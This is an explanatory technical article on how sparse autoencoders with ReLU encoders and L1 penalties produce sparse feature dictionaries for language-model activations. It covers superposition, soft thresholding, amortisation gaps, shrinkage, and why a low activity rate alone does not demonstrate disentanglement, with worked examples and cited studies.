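# How ReLU encoders and L1 penalties produce sparse feature dictionaries, and what a low activity rate shows about disentanglement

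## Dense activations, sparse codes and two ways to count activity

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network with one wide hidden layer that rewrites the internal activity of another neural network as a long list of numbers, most of them exactly zero. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, use SAEs mainly on language models. They hope that each nonzero number will stand for one property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in Korean. In the original design, the zeros come from a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty, and often well under one per cent of the list is nonzero on a given input. People have often taken that small share as a sign that the SAE has separated features that the model had mixed together.

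### Neurons that respond to several things

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic paper that much later work on SAEs builds on, studied a deliberately small model with one layer, whose activation vectors had 512 entries, one per neuron. These vectors had already passed through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and on random examples of text the average neuron was zero 54% of the time. They are still dense compared with sparse codes, because more than two hundred neurons are active on a typical token.

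An activation vector is hard to interpret neuron by neuron because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in this model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic, while a neuron that responds to a single concept is monosemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), adds a causal condition. Under its definition, a neuron is polysemantic if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and changing its value changes the model's behaviour on both.

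The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. (A feature here is an underlying factor or concept that the network represents.) It can do so if each feature gets its own direction in the space of activations and the directions are not all at right angles. Take a layer with only two numbers and three features, spaced evenly around a circle:

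$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The first number is polysemantic because it changes whenever any of the three features is present, even though each feature has its own direction. If only one feature is present, we can tell which one it is from the vector's direction. If all three are present at equal strength, they cancel to zero and we can't tell that any of them was present. Superposition therefore works only when features are rarely present together. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and remarked that languages are natural candidates for this kind of sharing because they almost never occur at the same place in a text.

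Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. It predicts polysemantic neurons, but their presence does not prove it. Barez and colleagues point to work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons to give every feature its own.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE takes an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries, turns it into a code $f$ with $m$ entries, and turns the code back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

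$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each of the $m$ hidden units is a latent, and its value on an input is one entry of $f$. The vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a learned offset that lets the code describe only how an activation vector differs from a typical one. Bricken and colleagues initialize it at the geometric median of the data. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ works as a template for one latent, and its dot product with the input scores how well the input matches. The latent's entry in $b_{\text{enc}}$ raises or lowers this score, and a negative entry acts as a threshold. The ReLU then sets every score below zero to zero.

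Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the original space, and the set of these directions is the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by the value of its latent, sums the results, and adds $b_{\text{dec}}$ back. Many papers call the latents features, but a latent may not capture a real feature of the network, so the two terms need to stay distinct.

Training adjusts all the weights to lower this loss, averaged over a large sample of activation vectors:

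$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i$$

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The other term is the L1 penalty, which is a sum of absolute values. Since a ReLU never outputs a negative number, the penalty here is the sum of the latents. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows at the same rate whether a latent is small or large, so it can push latents all the way to zero.

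The SAE needs both the reconstruction term and the penalty. With only the penalty, the loss is lowest when the code is all zeros. The theory text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the reconstruction term keeps the encoder from producing sparse labels that fail to preserve the activation. With only the reconstruction term, the SAE could copy each neuron's value into its own latent. For the 512 neurons above, which are never negative, this would reconstruct the activations perfectly without separating any features. The penalty also distinguishes between codes that reconstruct equally well. In the two-number layer, the codes $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 2, 1)$ both rebuild $d_2$ exactly, since the three directions sum to zero, but the penalty is $\lambda$ for the first and $4\lambda$ for the second.

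Halving every latent and doubling the length of every dictionary direction halves the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction or making the code sparser. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing each direction at length one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applied the method to Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet, instead multiplies each latent's penalty by the length of its direction.

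Values of $\lambda$ are hard to compare between papers. Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the entries of the vector but sum the penalty over the latents. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which trains a ReLU encoder with 8,192 latents on image activations, averages both. All else equal, the same $\lambda$ then penalizes each latent 8,192 times less than a summed penalty would. Measuring how sparse a code is therefore requires counting its nonzero activations.

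The hidden layer of an SAE is wider than its input. In an ordinary autoencoder it is narrower, which forces the network to compress, so people often call it a bottleneck. The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely had 4,096 latents for 512 neurons, and their largest had 131,072. SAEs are made this wide because of superposition. If the features outnumber the neurons, a dictionary of 512 directions is too small to hold them all. Instead of compressing the input into fewer dimensions, an SAE limits how many latents are active at once.

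Because the code is wider than the activation, the SAE has to infer 4,096 numbers from 512. Infinitely many codes fit, and only the assumption that nearly all the entries are zero narrows the choice. Finding the sparsest code exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The SAE's encoder approximates it with a single matrix multiplication followed by a ReLU.

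Newer designs produce zeros in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch, for an average of $k$ per input, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. A finding about one of these designs may not hold for an SAE with an L1 penalty.

### Counting across a row and down a column

An SAE encoder's output forms a table with one row for each token and one column for each latent, and almost every cell is zero.

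L0 is the number of nonzero cells in a row, or the number of latents active on that token. Papers usually report its average over many tokens. The activity rate is L0 divided by the number of latents. The firing frequency of a single latent is the number of nonzero cells in its column divided by the number of tokens. Bricken and colleagues call this frequency feature density, and report values typically between one token in a thousand and one in a million.

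If 20 of 4,096 latents are active on each token, the activity rate is 20/4,096, or 0.49%. Over a million tokens, the table has 20 million nonzero cells, so each latent is active on about 4,883 tokens on average, which is also 0.49%. The average activity rate and the average firing frequency are always equal because both are the number of nonzero cells divided by the total number of cells.

L0 and the activity rate are averages, so they don't show how activity is distributed across latents. They are the same whether each of the 4,096 latents fires on 0.49% of tokens or the same 20 latents fire on every token and the other 4,076 never fire. The second dictionary would be close to useless as a list of features. Distinguishing the two cases requires the firing frequencies of individual latents.

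The L1 penalty does not count active latents either, as the LessWrong post *faithful vs interpretable sparse autoencoder evals* points out. A code with one latent at 50 has an L1 sum of 50 and an L0 of 1, while a code with a hundred latents at 0.1 has an L1 sum of 10 and an L0 of 100. Training lowers the sum, and in practice the count falls too, but the two measures need not rank codes in the same order.

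Another weakness of the activity rate is that it depends on the width of the dictionary. If 20 latents stay active while the dictionary grows from 4,096 latents to 40,960, the rate falls from 0.49% to 0.049%. Padding the original dictionary with 36,864 latents that never fire would produce the same apparent improvement without changing any reconstruction.

Templeton and colleagues trained three L1 SAEs on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. Many latents in the wider dictionaries were dead, which they define as inactive on every token in a sample of ten million. The table gives the upper bounds on activity rates that follow from these figures.

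| Latents in the SAE of Templeton and colleagues | Share of dead latents | Activity rate, all latents | Activity rate, live latents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | below 0.029% | below 0.029% |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | below 0.0072% | below 0.011% |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | below 0.0009% | below 0.0026% |

The bound falls by a factor of 32 from the narrowest dictionary to the widest, or by about 11 if dead latents are excluded. In a TopK SAE, the activity rate depends even more directly on width, because the designer chooses both $k$ and the width. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a TopK SAE with 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4, whose activity rate was largely fixed before training. L0 is safer for comparing dictionaries of different widths.

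### Sparse, non-overlapping, monosemantic, disentangled

Discussions of SAEs often slide between these four words as if they named one virtue. They come apart quite easily.

A code is sparse if few latents are active on each input. It is non-overlapping if different inputs activate different latents, where the overlap of two inputs is the number of latents active on both. A dictionary in which the same 20 latents always fire is sparse but has the maximum possible overlap. Overlap is not always a fault. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) scores a latent higher when the images that activate it also share many other active latents, because a latent for bird wings should tend to fire alongside latents for beaks and feathers. The paper tests this measure on TopK and BatchTopK SAEs for image models, and notes that there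 is no consensus on how to define or measure monosemanticity.

A code can be sparse, with no two latents firing on the same input, and still not be monosemantic, because monosemanticity depends on what each latent responds to. Suppose one latent fires on citations and dialogue, another on HTTP requests and Korean text, and every token activates exactly one of them. No sparser code could register all four kinds of text, yet both latents are polysemantic. When Bricken and colleagues trained language models, rather than SAEs, so that only one neuron could be active at a time, the neurons were still polysemantic.

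They explain why with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive, equally common features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires on one feature only, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires on two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so the polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss. The example uses cross-entropy loss on token predictions, whereas an SAE minimises squared error, under which the preference can vanish or reverse. It therefore shows that extreme sparsity does not rule out polysemanticity, but not that SAEs are polysemantic.

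Disentanglement requires more than sparse activity. Each unit must track one underlying factor and be unaffected by the others. The idea goes back at least to the 2012 review *Representation Learning*, which observed that the factors behind real data tend to change independently and only a few at a time. In *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, Almudévar and Ortega (2024) report that no definition is widely accepted and describe three properties that researchers have come to ask for. Modularity means that each unit captures at most one factor. Compactness means that each factor is captured by a single unit. Explicitness means that the representation as a whole keeps all the information about the factors.

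Monosemanticity is close to modularity but does not imply compactness. Ten latents might each fire only on Korean text, one for news, one for recipes, one for film subtitles and so on. Each would be monosemantic in the sense that it responds only to Korean, but none would fire on all Korean text. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found roughly this pattern in several kinds of SAE, including ReLU SAEs. Most latents were sensitive to one concept, but the concepts were spread across many latents. Some authors nevertheless merge disentanglement with monosemanticity. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), for example, defines disentanglement as converting a polysemantic signal into monosemantic components.

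Correlated factors make disentanglement even harder to measure. Bananas are mostly yellow, so a unit that tracks only banana shapes will still carry information about colour. Almudévar and Ortega therefore propose a conditional test, in which the shape unit should carry no further information about colour once the shape is known. Concepts in text are often correlated, so a test that assumes independence could fail an SAE that had disentangled them correctly.

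Of these four properties, an activity rate measures only sparsity. It measures how many latents fire, while the other three properties depend on what the latents fire on. A low rate therefore can't show on its own that an SAE has separated a network's features. That conclusion also needs support from a theorem, an experiment with known features or a comparison with dictionaries that have learned nothing.

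## How a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty set most entries to zero

In an encoder with random weights and zero biases, about half of the scores on a typical input are negative, and the ReLU sets those to zero. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, that leaves about 2,000 active, an activity rate of about 50%. Training with the L1 penalty lowers the rate, often to below 1%.

### The best value for one latent

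Suppose an SAE has only one latent, its decoder direction $d$ has length one, and the input is $x = g\,d$, which is that direction at strength $g$. Leaving the encoder aside for the moment, we can ask which value $a$ of the latent gives the lowest loss:

$$\min_{a \ge 0}\; (g - a)^2 + \lambda a$$

The slope of this loss with respect to $a$ is $-2(g - a) + \lambda$, which equals zero at $a = g - \lambda/2$. If $g$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, that value is negative and so not allowed. The slope is then positive for every allowed $a$, and the best choice is the smallest one, $a = 0$. Both cases fit in one formula:

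$$a = \max\!\big(0,\; g - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big)$$

The usual name for this operation is soft thresholding. With $\lambda = 0.4$ the threshold is 0.2, so an input of 1.0 becomes 0.8, an input of 0.5 becomes 0.3, and an input of 0.15 becomes 0. Ignoring the input of 0.15 costs a squared error of 0.0225. A latent value of 0.05 would cut the error to 0.01 but add a penalty of 0.02, for a worse total of 0.03. (The 0.2 that the larger inputs lose is shrinkage, which has consequences of its own.)

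The formula also covers inputs that do not lie along $d$. Since $d$ has length one,

$$\lVert x - a\,d \rVert_2^2 = (d \cdot x - a)^2 + \text{terms without } a,$$

so the only thing that matters about the input is its dot product with the direction, and $g$ stands for $d \cdot x$.

### Why a squared penalty leaves no zeros

Replacing $\lambda a$ with $\lambda a^2$ means the penalty no longer sets any entry to zero, because the loss $(g-a)^2 + \lambda a^2$ has its minimum at $a = g/(1+\lambda)$, which is positive whenever $g$ is.

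| Input strength $g$ | L1 penalty, $\lambda = 0.4$ | Squared penalty, $\lambda = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.11 |

The two penalties have different effects because their slopes differ at $a = 0$. Raising a latent from zero initially reduces the squared error at a rate of $2g$. The L1 penalty rises at a rate of $\lambda$ however small the latent is, so the latent stays at zero if $2g$ is less than $\lambda$. The squared penalty rises at a rate of $2\lambda a$, which is zero at $a = 0$, so any positive input makes the latent active. Increasing $\lambda$ shrinks the latent but doesn't set it to zero. At $\lambda = 10$, the input of 0.15 still gives 0.014, which counts as active.

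Any penalty with a positive slope at zero would set the entries for weak inputs to zero. The L1 penalty is the simplest of these, and for a fixed dictionary it also keeps the loss convex, so the search for a code can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

### A ReLU with a negative bias is the threshold

An SAE does not solve a minimisation problem for each input. But if the encoder's template for the latent is $d$ and its bias is $-\lambda/2$, the output is

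$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(d \cdot x - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big),$$

which is soft thresholding exactly. Goroshin and LeCun (2013), in *Saturating Auto-Encoders*, pointed this out a decade before the current work on language models. They trained autoencoders on images with a two-sided soft threshold and with a ReLU, and the learned features were nearly identical.

The ReLU and the penalty depend on each other to set most entries to zero. Without the ReLU, the encoder is linear and each score is exactly zero only for inputs on one plane perpendicular to its template, so the penalty makes scores small but hardly ever zero. The ReLU can output zeros without the penalty, but then only the reconstruction term in the loss favours a low bias over a high one.

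A threshold of 0.2 can set most of a wide dictionary's latents to zero because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are close to perpendicular. Two random directions in 512 dimensions have a cosine of typical size $1/\sqrt{512}$, or about 0.044. If an input consists of one feature at strength 1, a latent with a random direction has about three chances in a million of scoring above 0.2. The true chance is much higher because learned directions are not random and real activations contain several features at once.

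### The encoder as one step of a longer algorithm

With many latents, the best code for an input minimises

$$\lVert x - D a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0,$$

where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary directions. If the directions overlap, we can't threshold each latent separately, because the best value for one depends on how much of the input the others have already accounted for. The classic method is the iterative soft-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), which repeats this update:

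$$a \;\leftarrow\; \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(a + \eta\, D^{\top}(x - D a) - \eta\,\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Big)$$

The vector $x - Da$ is the residual, the part of the input that the current code does not reconstruct. Multiplying it by $D^{\top}$ gives each direction a score, which is its dot product with the residual. The algorithm moves each latent by its score times a step size $\eta$, subtracts a threshold, and clips negative values to zero. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which starts from a code of all zeros and repeats the update until the code stops changing.

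At $a = 0$ the residual is the whole input, so the first update gives

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\eta\, D^{\top} x - \eta\,\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Big).$$

This has the form of an SAE encoder with $W_{\text{enc}} = \eta D^{\top}$ and every bias equal to $-\eta\lambda/2$. (A real SAE first subtracts the offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ from $x$.) The step size $\eta$ scales all the values but doesn't change which are zero. The *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) writes the general update as a threshold applied to $W_e x + S y$, where $y$ is the current code. Here $S = I - \eta D^{\top} D$, which accounts for how the latents affect each other. The term $S y$ is zero in the first update because $y$ starts at 0, and an SAE encoder performs only that update.

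An SAE also learns $W_{\text{enc}}$ and a separate bias for each latent, instead of copying them from the dictionary and $\lambda$. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines an SAE as amortised sparse inference. "Amortised" means that the encoder is trained once and then approximates the solution for every later input. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's code and the best code.

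Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives what a fully solved code looks like. For directions of length one and the loss used here, each latent satisfies

$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(d_i \cdot x \;-\; \sum_{j \neq i} (d_i \cdot d_j)\, a_j \;-\; \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Big).$$

The sum in the middle is lateral inhibition: an active latent lowers the scores of latents whose directions resemble its own. A plain SAE uses the same formula without this sum. If all the directions are perpendicular, the sum vanishes and a single step is exact, but a wide dictionary has more latents than dimensions, so its directions can't all be perpendicular. Dorrell notes that learning the encoder separately from the decoder relaxes the condition somewhat, for instance when no two directions have a positive dot product. The three evenly spaced directions in the earlier example meet this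 looser condition. Their cosines are all −0.5, so when one feature is present alone, the other two latents get negative scores and the ReLU sets them to zero without needing a bias.

Bricken and colleagues tried several iterative methods before choosing a single-step encoder, partly because an SAE scales easily to very large datasets, and theirs had 8 billion activation vectors. They also worried that iterative methods might be too powerful and recover features that the language model itself cannot access. A model's own layers resemble an SAE encoder, so a feature that only a long optimisation can extract may play no part in the model's computation. This second concern is about which features a dictionary should contain, so it would apply even if iterative methods took no extra compute.

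### What one step loses

Suppose a dictionary has a direction for Korean text and one for Japanese text, with a cosine of 0.3 between them, and a token contains only the Korean feature at strength 1. The Korean latent scores 1.0 and the Japanese latent scores 0.3. With the standard threshold of 0.2, one step leaves the Korean latent at 0.8 and falsely activates the Japanese latent at 0.1.

Further steps of ISTA correct it. With $\eta = 1$, the next update subtracts the part of the Japanese score that the Korean latent already accounts for, which is $0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.24$. This leaves 0.06, well below the threshold, so the Japanese latent goes to zero. The code moves from (0.8, 0.1) to (0.77, 0) and then to (0.8, 0), where it stays.

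An SAE has no second step, so it needs a lower bias. A bias of −0.35 turns the Japanese latent's score of 0.3 into −0.05, which the ReLU sets to zero. But the same bias also applies on Japanese tokens, so a Japanese feature at strength 1 now comes out as 0.65 instead of 0.8, and one at strength 0.3 becomes 0. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) illustrates the same trade-off with a latent whose score is low but not always negative when its feature is absent. A higher bias lets false activations through, and a lower one underestimates the true ones.

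The encoder can also reduce interference by learning a template for Japanese that differs from the Japanese direction. If the template is perpendicular to the Korean direction, Korean no longer interferes, even without a bias. This works for two directions, but it fails in a dictionary with more directions than dimensions, because a template perpendicular to all the other directions would normally have to be zero. An SAE can therefore avoid the worst interference, such as that between features that often occur together and have strongly overlapping directions, but some interference has to remain.

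*From Approximation to Emergence* gives a general formula in which the projection of an activation onto one feature's direction equals that feature's value plus the values of all the other active features, each multiplied by its cosine with that direction. The interference from these other features grows with the number that are active. With 20 features active at strength 1 in 512 dimensions, again with random directions, the interference on a latent whose own feature is inactive has a standard deviation of about 0.2. A threshold of 0.2 would therefore let through more than 600 false activations per input in a dictionary of 4,096. Lowering the biases to −0.8 would cut this to about one false activation for every ten inputs, but a feature at strength 1 would then come out at only 0.2. Making the template five times longer, with a bias of −4, would restore the 1.0 but exaggerate differences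 in strength, so that 1.2 would become 2.0 and 0.9 would become 0.5.

In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) consider codes with up to $K$ nonzero entries, where $K$ is at least 2, compressed into fewer dimensions than there are entries. They prove that a linear map followed by a fixed nonlinearity must have a nonzero amortisation gap, even when there are enough dimensions for an ideal method to recover every code. They illustrate this with three latents and a two-number activation. The codes with at most two nonzero entries fill three different planes, but the encoder's scores before the nonlinearity all lie in a single plane, and applying a function to each score separately can't recover every code. The theorem concerns encoders that must handle all such codes. An encoder can still do well on data that uses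 only some of the possible combinations, so earlier recovery guarantees for ReLU autoencoders don't contradict the theorem.

In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) instead study how to infer the probability that a feature is present. They assume independent on-off features and Gaussian noise, and prove that if a feature's direction is neither perpendicular nor parallel to some other feature's direction, no function of a single projection gives the exact probability for every input. A single projection can't fully account for explaining away, where evidence for one cause makes another less likely. For example, wet grass suggests rain or a sprinkler, but if the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less so. How much one clue counts depends on the others, but a fixed projection weighs them the same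 way every time. The result covers ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, as well as BatchTopK SAEs that use a fixed threshold after training. It doesn't cover TopK SAEs, where whether a latent fires depends on the scores of all the others. An encoder can get a probability wrong and still be right to set that entry to zero, so the theorem limits accuracy more directly than it limits sparsity.

It is less clear how much the missing steps matter in practice. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained several kinds of SAE, including ReLU SAEs, on synthetic data, then kept the learned dictionary and replaced the encoder with FISTA, a faster version of ISTA. This hardly improved recovery of the true features, whether FISTA started from zero or from the SAE's own code. When FISTA used the true dictionary instead, it recovered the features almost perfectly. The encoder was imperfect, but the directions the SAE had learned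 caused more of the error.

Results on language models are mixed too. Vafaii and colleagues built an iterative method that takes ten steps per input and tested it on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with 524,288 latents. A classifier limited to one latent per concept averaged 78.9% accuracy with their method, 77.4% with a BatchTopK variant that encodes in one pass, and 75.1% with another iterative method that takes twenty steps. Their method also trains its dictionary differently, so the gain can't be attributed to the extra steps alone, and the comparison did not include an SAE with an L1 penalty.

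### How the gradients drive latents to zero

So far the thresholds have been given. In training, the SAE has to find them by gradient descent, which nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. For a latent that is active on some input, the slope of the loss with respect to its value is

$$\lambda - 2\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}).$$

The $\lambda$ term pushes a latent down with the same strength whether its value is 0.01 or 10. The reconstruction error term pushes the latent up if the residual still contains some of the latent's direction, and further down if the reconstruction has overshot. The two terms balance when the residual along $d_i$ equals $\lambda/2$, which is the soft threshold again.

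When a latent is inactive on an input, a small change to its encoder weights or bias leaves its score negative and its output at zero. The gradients of the reconstruction error and the L1 penalty with respect to those parameters are therefore zero on that input. Because the penalty acts only on active latents, its gradient with respect to a latent's bias, averaged over the data, is $\lambda$ times the latent's firing frequency.

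Suppose Korean and Japanese are equally common and never appear together, both features have strength 1, and the encoder's templates stay equal to the dictionary directions. If the Japanese latent has a bias of −0.2, each Korean token falsely activates it. This makes the reconstruction overshoot, so the error and the penalty both push the activation down, with a combined slope of 0.48, and the bias falls. Once the bias passes −0.30, Korean tokens no longer activate the latent or affect its bias. Japanese tokens still do, and on those the error outweighs the penalty and pushes the bias back up. The bias therefore settles at −0.30, where the false activations just disappear, although −0.2 would be best for Japanese tokens alone. A bias of −0.35 would prevent false activations with some margin, but gradient descent would not keep it there in this example. If Korean were much rarer than Japanese,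 the downward push would be weaker and some false activations would remain.

A latent that outputs zero on every input receives no gradient, so it stays dead. Goroshin and LeCun found that many units would keep their random starting weights under a strong penalty, so they began each run with no penalty and raised it to full strength in steps of a tenth, training for 30 passes over the data at each step.

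### Why training does not penalise the count

If the aim is few active latents, an L0 penalty, which adds a fixed amount to the loss for each active latent, seems more natural than L1. For a single latent, it has the advantage of leaving values above the cut-off unchanged. With a penalty of 0.04, keeping the latent active lowers the loss only if $g^2$ exceeds 0.04, so the cut-off is again 0.2. Inputs of 1.0 and 0.5 keep their full values, and an input of 0.15 becomes 0.

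Plain gradient descent can't find this solution because the count of active latents doesn't change when a latent moves from 0.15 to 0.14. The count changes only when the latent reaches zero, where it jumps and its slope is undefined. As Barez and colleagues put it, the derivative of L0 is zero almost everywhere and gives no useful signal. In the example, a latent at 0.15 reconstructs its input perfectly, so the total slope is zero and the latent stays there, with a loss of 0.04. Setting it to zero would reduce the loss to 0.0225, but the slope near 0.15 doesn't reflect this. The L1 penalty provides a slope all the way down to zero, but it also penalises the size of latents that should be large.

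Rajamanoharan and colleagues train on L0 by using JumpReLU, which sets scores below a learned threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. The loss on a single input jumps when the threshold passes the latent's score, but the average loss over many inputs changes smoothly. Raising the threshold slightly sets the latent to zero on the few inputs whose scores lie just above it. On each of these inputs, the penalty falls by $\lambda$ and the reconstruction error changes. The slope of the average loss is the average net change on these inputs multiplied by the density of scores at the threshold. They estimate this slope from inputs whose scores fall within a small window around the threshold, 0.001 wide in their experiments. TopK avoids the problem more simply, by fixing the number of active latents and dropping the penalty. According to Barez and colleagues, the L1 SAE now serves mainly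 as a baseline for designs like these.

### Closing the rescaling loophole

All the thresholds above apply to dictionary directions of length one. If the lengths aren't fixed, the SAE can lower its L1 penalty by shrinking its latents and stretching their directions to match, without setting any latent to zero.

The loophole also undoes zeros that the penalty had produced. If the direction has length $c$, the latent contributes $u = c\,a$ to the reconstruction, and the loss for one latent becomes

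$$(g - u)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{c}\, u.$$

This is the original problem with $\lambda/c$ in place of $\lambda$, so the threshold drops from $\lambda/2$ to $\lambda/(2c)$. At $c = 10$ the threshold is 0.02 instead of 0.2, and the input of 0.15 that used to give zero now contributes 0.13. As $c$ grows, the penalty approaches zero and the SAE trains on reconstruction alone.

Like Bricken and colleagues, O'Neill and colleagues hold every decoder direction at length one for all the methods they compare. Goroshin and LeCun rescaled their directions to length one after every ten updates. Templeton and colleagues instead use a weighted penalty of $\lambda\, c\, a = \lambda u$ for each latent, so stretching the direction does not lower the penalty. They treat the product $u$ as the feature's activation and the direction rescaled to length one as the feature's direction.

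The two remedies, unit-length directions and a weighted penalty, have the same best solutions, up to the scale of each latent. Dorrell proves this for dictionary learning in general and notes that the argument still holds with a ReLU encoder, because shrinking a ReLU's input shrinks its output by the same factor. He concludes that any improvement from weighting the penalty must come from easier optimisation. Consistent with this, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had to reset dead latents repeatedly when they trained gated SAEs with unit-length directions, but no longer needed to with the weighted penalty. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly.

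## Side effects of the L1 penalty on values and on unused latents

The L1 penalty subtracts $\lambda/2$ from every entry that survives the soft threshold. This shrinkage distorts comparisons between features. In the earlier example, it reduced strengths of 1.0 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.3, so a feature twice as strong as another looked 2.7 times as strong. Shrinkage doesn't change which latents are active, so the activity rate stays the same, but it makes the latents' values poor measures of feature strength.

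### How much the values shrink

Wright and Sharkey drew attention to the problem in 2024. They derived that an SAE learns a feature of strength $g$ as $g - cd/2$, where $c$ is the coefficient of the L1 penalty and $d$ is the number of entries in the activation vector. This differs from the earlier $g - \lambda/2$ only because their loss averages the squared error over the entries:

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + c \sum_i f_i$$

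Multiplying this loss by $d$ doesn't move its minimum and gives the earlier loss with $\lambda = cd$. In the experiments, $c$ was 0.002 and $d$ was 512, so by the formula the penalty should reduce each active latent by 0.512 and eliminate features weaker than that.

The formula describes one latent on its own. If two latents are active and their directions have a cosine of $\rho$, the best code lowers each of them by $\lambda/(2(1+\rho))$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, each value falls by 0.15 at a cosine of 0.3 and by 0.29 at a cosine of −0.3. Shrinkage therefore depends on which latents are active together, so adding a fixed offset to every value would not correct it.

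Wright and Sharkey trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on each of the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small open language model. In the first five layers, the reconstructions were on average 84% to 89% as long as the original activation vectors, compared with 99.5% in the last layer.

These ratios overstate shrinkage, because a reconstruction that misses part of its input is shorter even if every active latent has the right value. If the input is $(1, 1)$ and the SAE reconstructs only the first entry, as $(1, 0)$, the reconstruction is 71% as long as the input without any shrinkage. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, use a measure that avoids this:

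$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x} \cdot x]}$$

The factor $\gamma$ is the number by which every reconstruction should be divided to minimise the squared error. It is 1 if no overall rescaling would help and below 1 if the reconstructions are too small. For example, it is 1 for the reconstruction $(1, 0)$, and 0.8 for an SAE that turns a feature of strength 1.0 into 0.8. SAEs with an L1 penalty had a $\gamma$ below 1 on both a one-layer language model and Pythia-2.8B, and on the one-layer model it fell further as $\lambda$ rose. Raising $\lambda$ to get a lower activity rate therefore makes the remaining values less accurate.

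Wright and Sharkey also tried to repair their SAEs after training. They froze the encoder, so that the same latents stayed active, and trained the other parts without the penalty. Learning one multiplier per latent reduced the reconstruction error by 6%, and also adjusting the decoder directions brought the reduction to 9%. Replacing the real activations with reconstructions raises the language model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, and the second repair removed 24% of that rise. When they let the encoder train too, far more latents became active, because the penalty was no longer lowering the scores.

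The repaired values rose by about the same amount for weak and strong features, as the formula predicts. But in the layer analysed most closely, values tended to rise more for latents that fired more frequently, with a correlation of 0.57 between the increase and the logarithm of the firing frequency. The formula has no term for frequency, so it doesn't fully explain shrinkage in a real dictionary.

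### Re-optimising only the values

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* tests for shrinkage more directly. After the encoder determines which latents are active, the test adjusts only their values to minimise the squared error, keeping the values non-negative and the decoder fixed. If the L1 penalty has shrunk the values, they should rise on average. They did in ReLU SAEs trained with L1, but not in TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty.

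In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) repeated the test on a toy network that compresses 32 synthetic features into eight numbers. Each feature is absent from 95% of inputs and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network represented 22 features and dropped the ten that its training loss weighted least. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 latents on the eight-number activations and refined their values on 5,000 activations held out from training.

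| SAE in Bal's test | Average L0 | Fall in squared error | Average change in active values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 4.23 | 91.2% | +22.5% |
| TopK | 4.00 | 64.8% | −0.05% |

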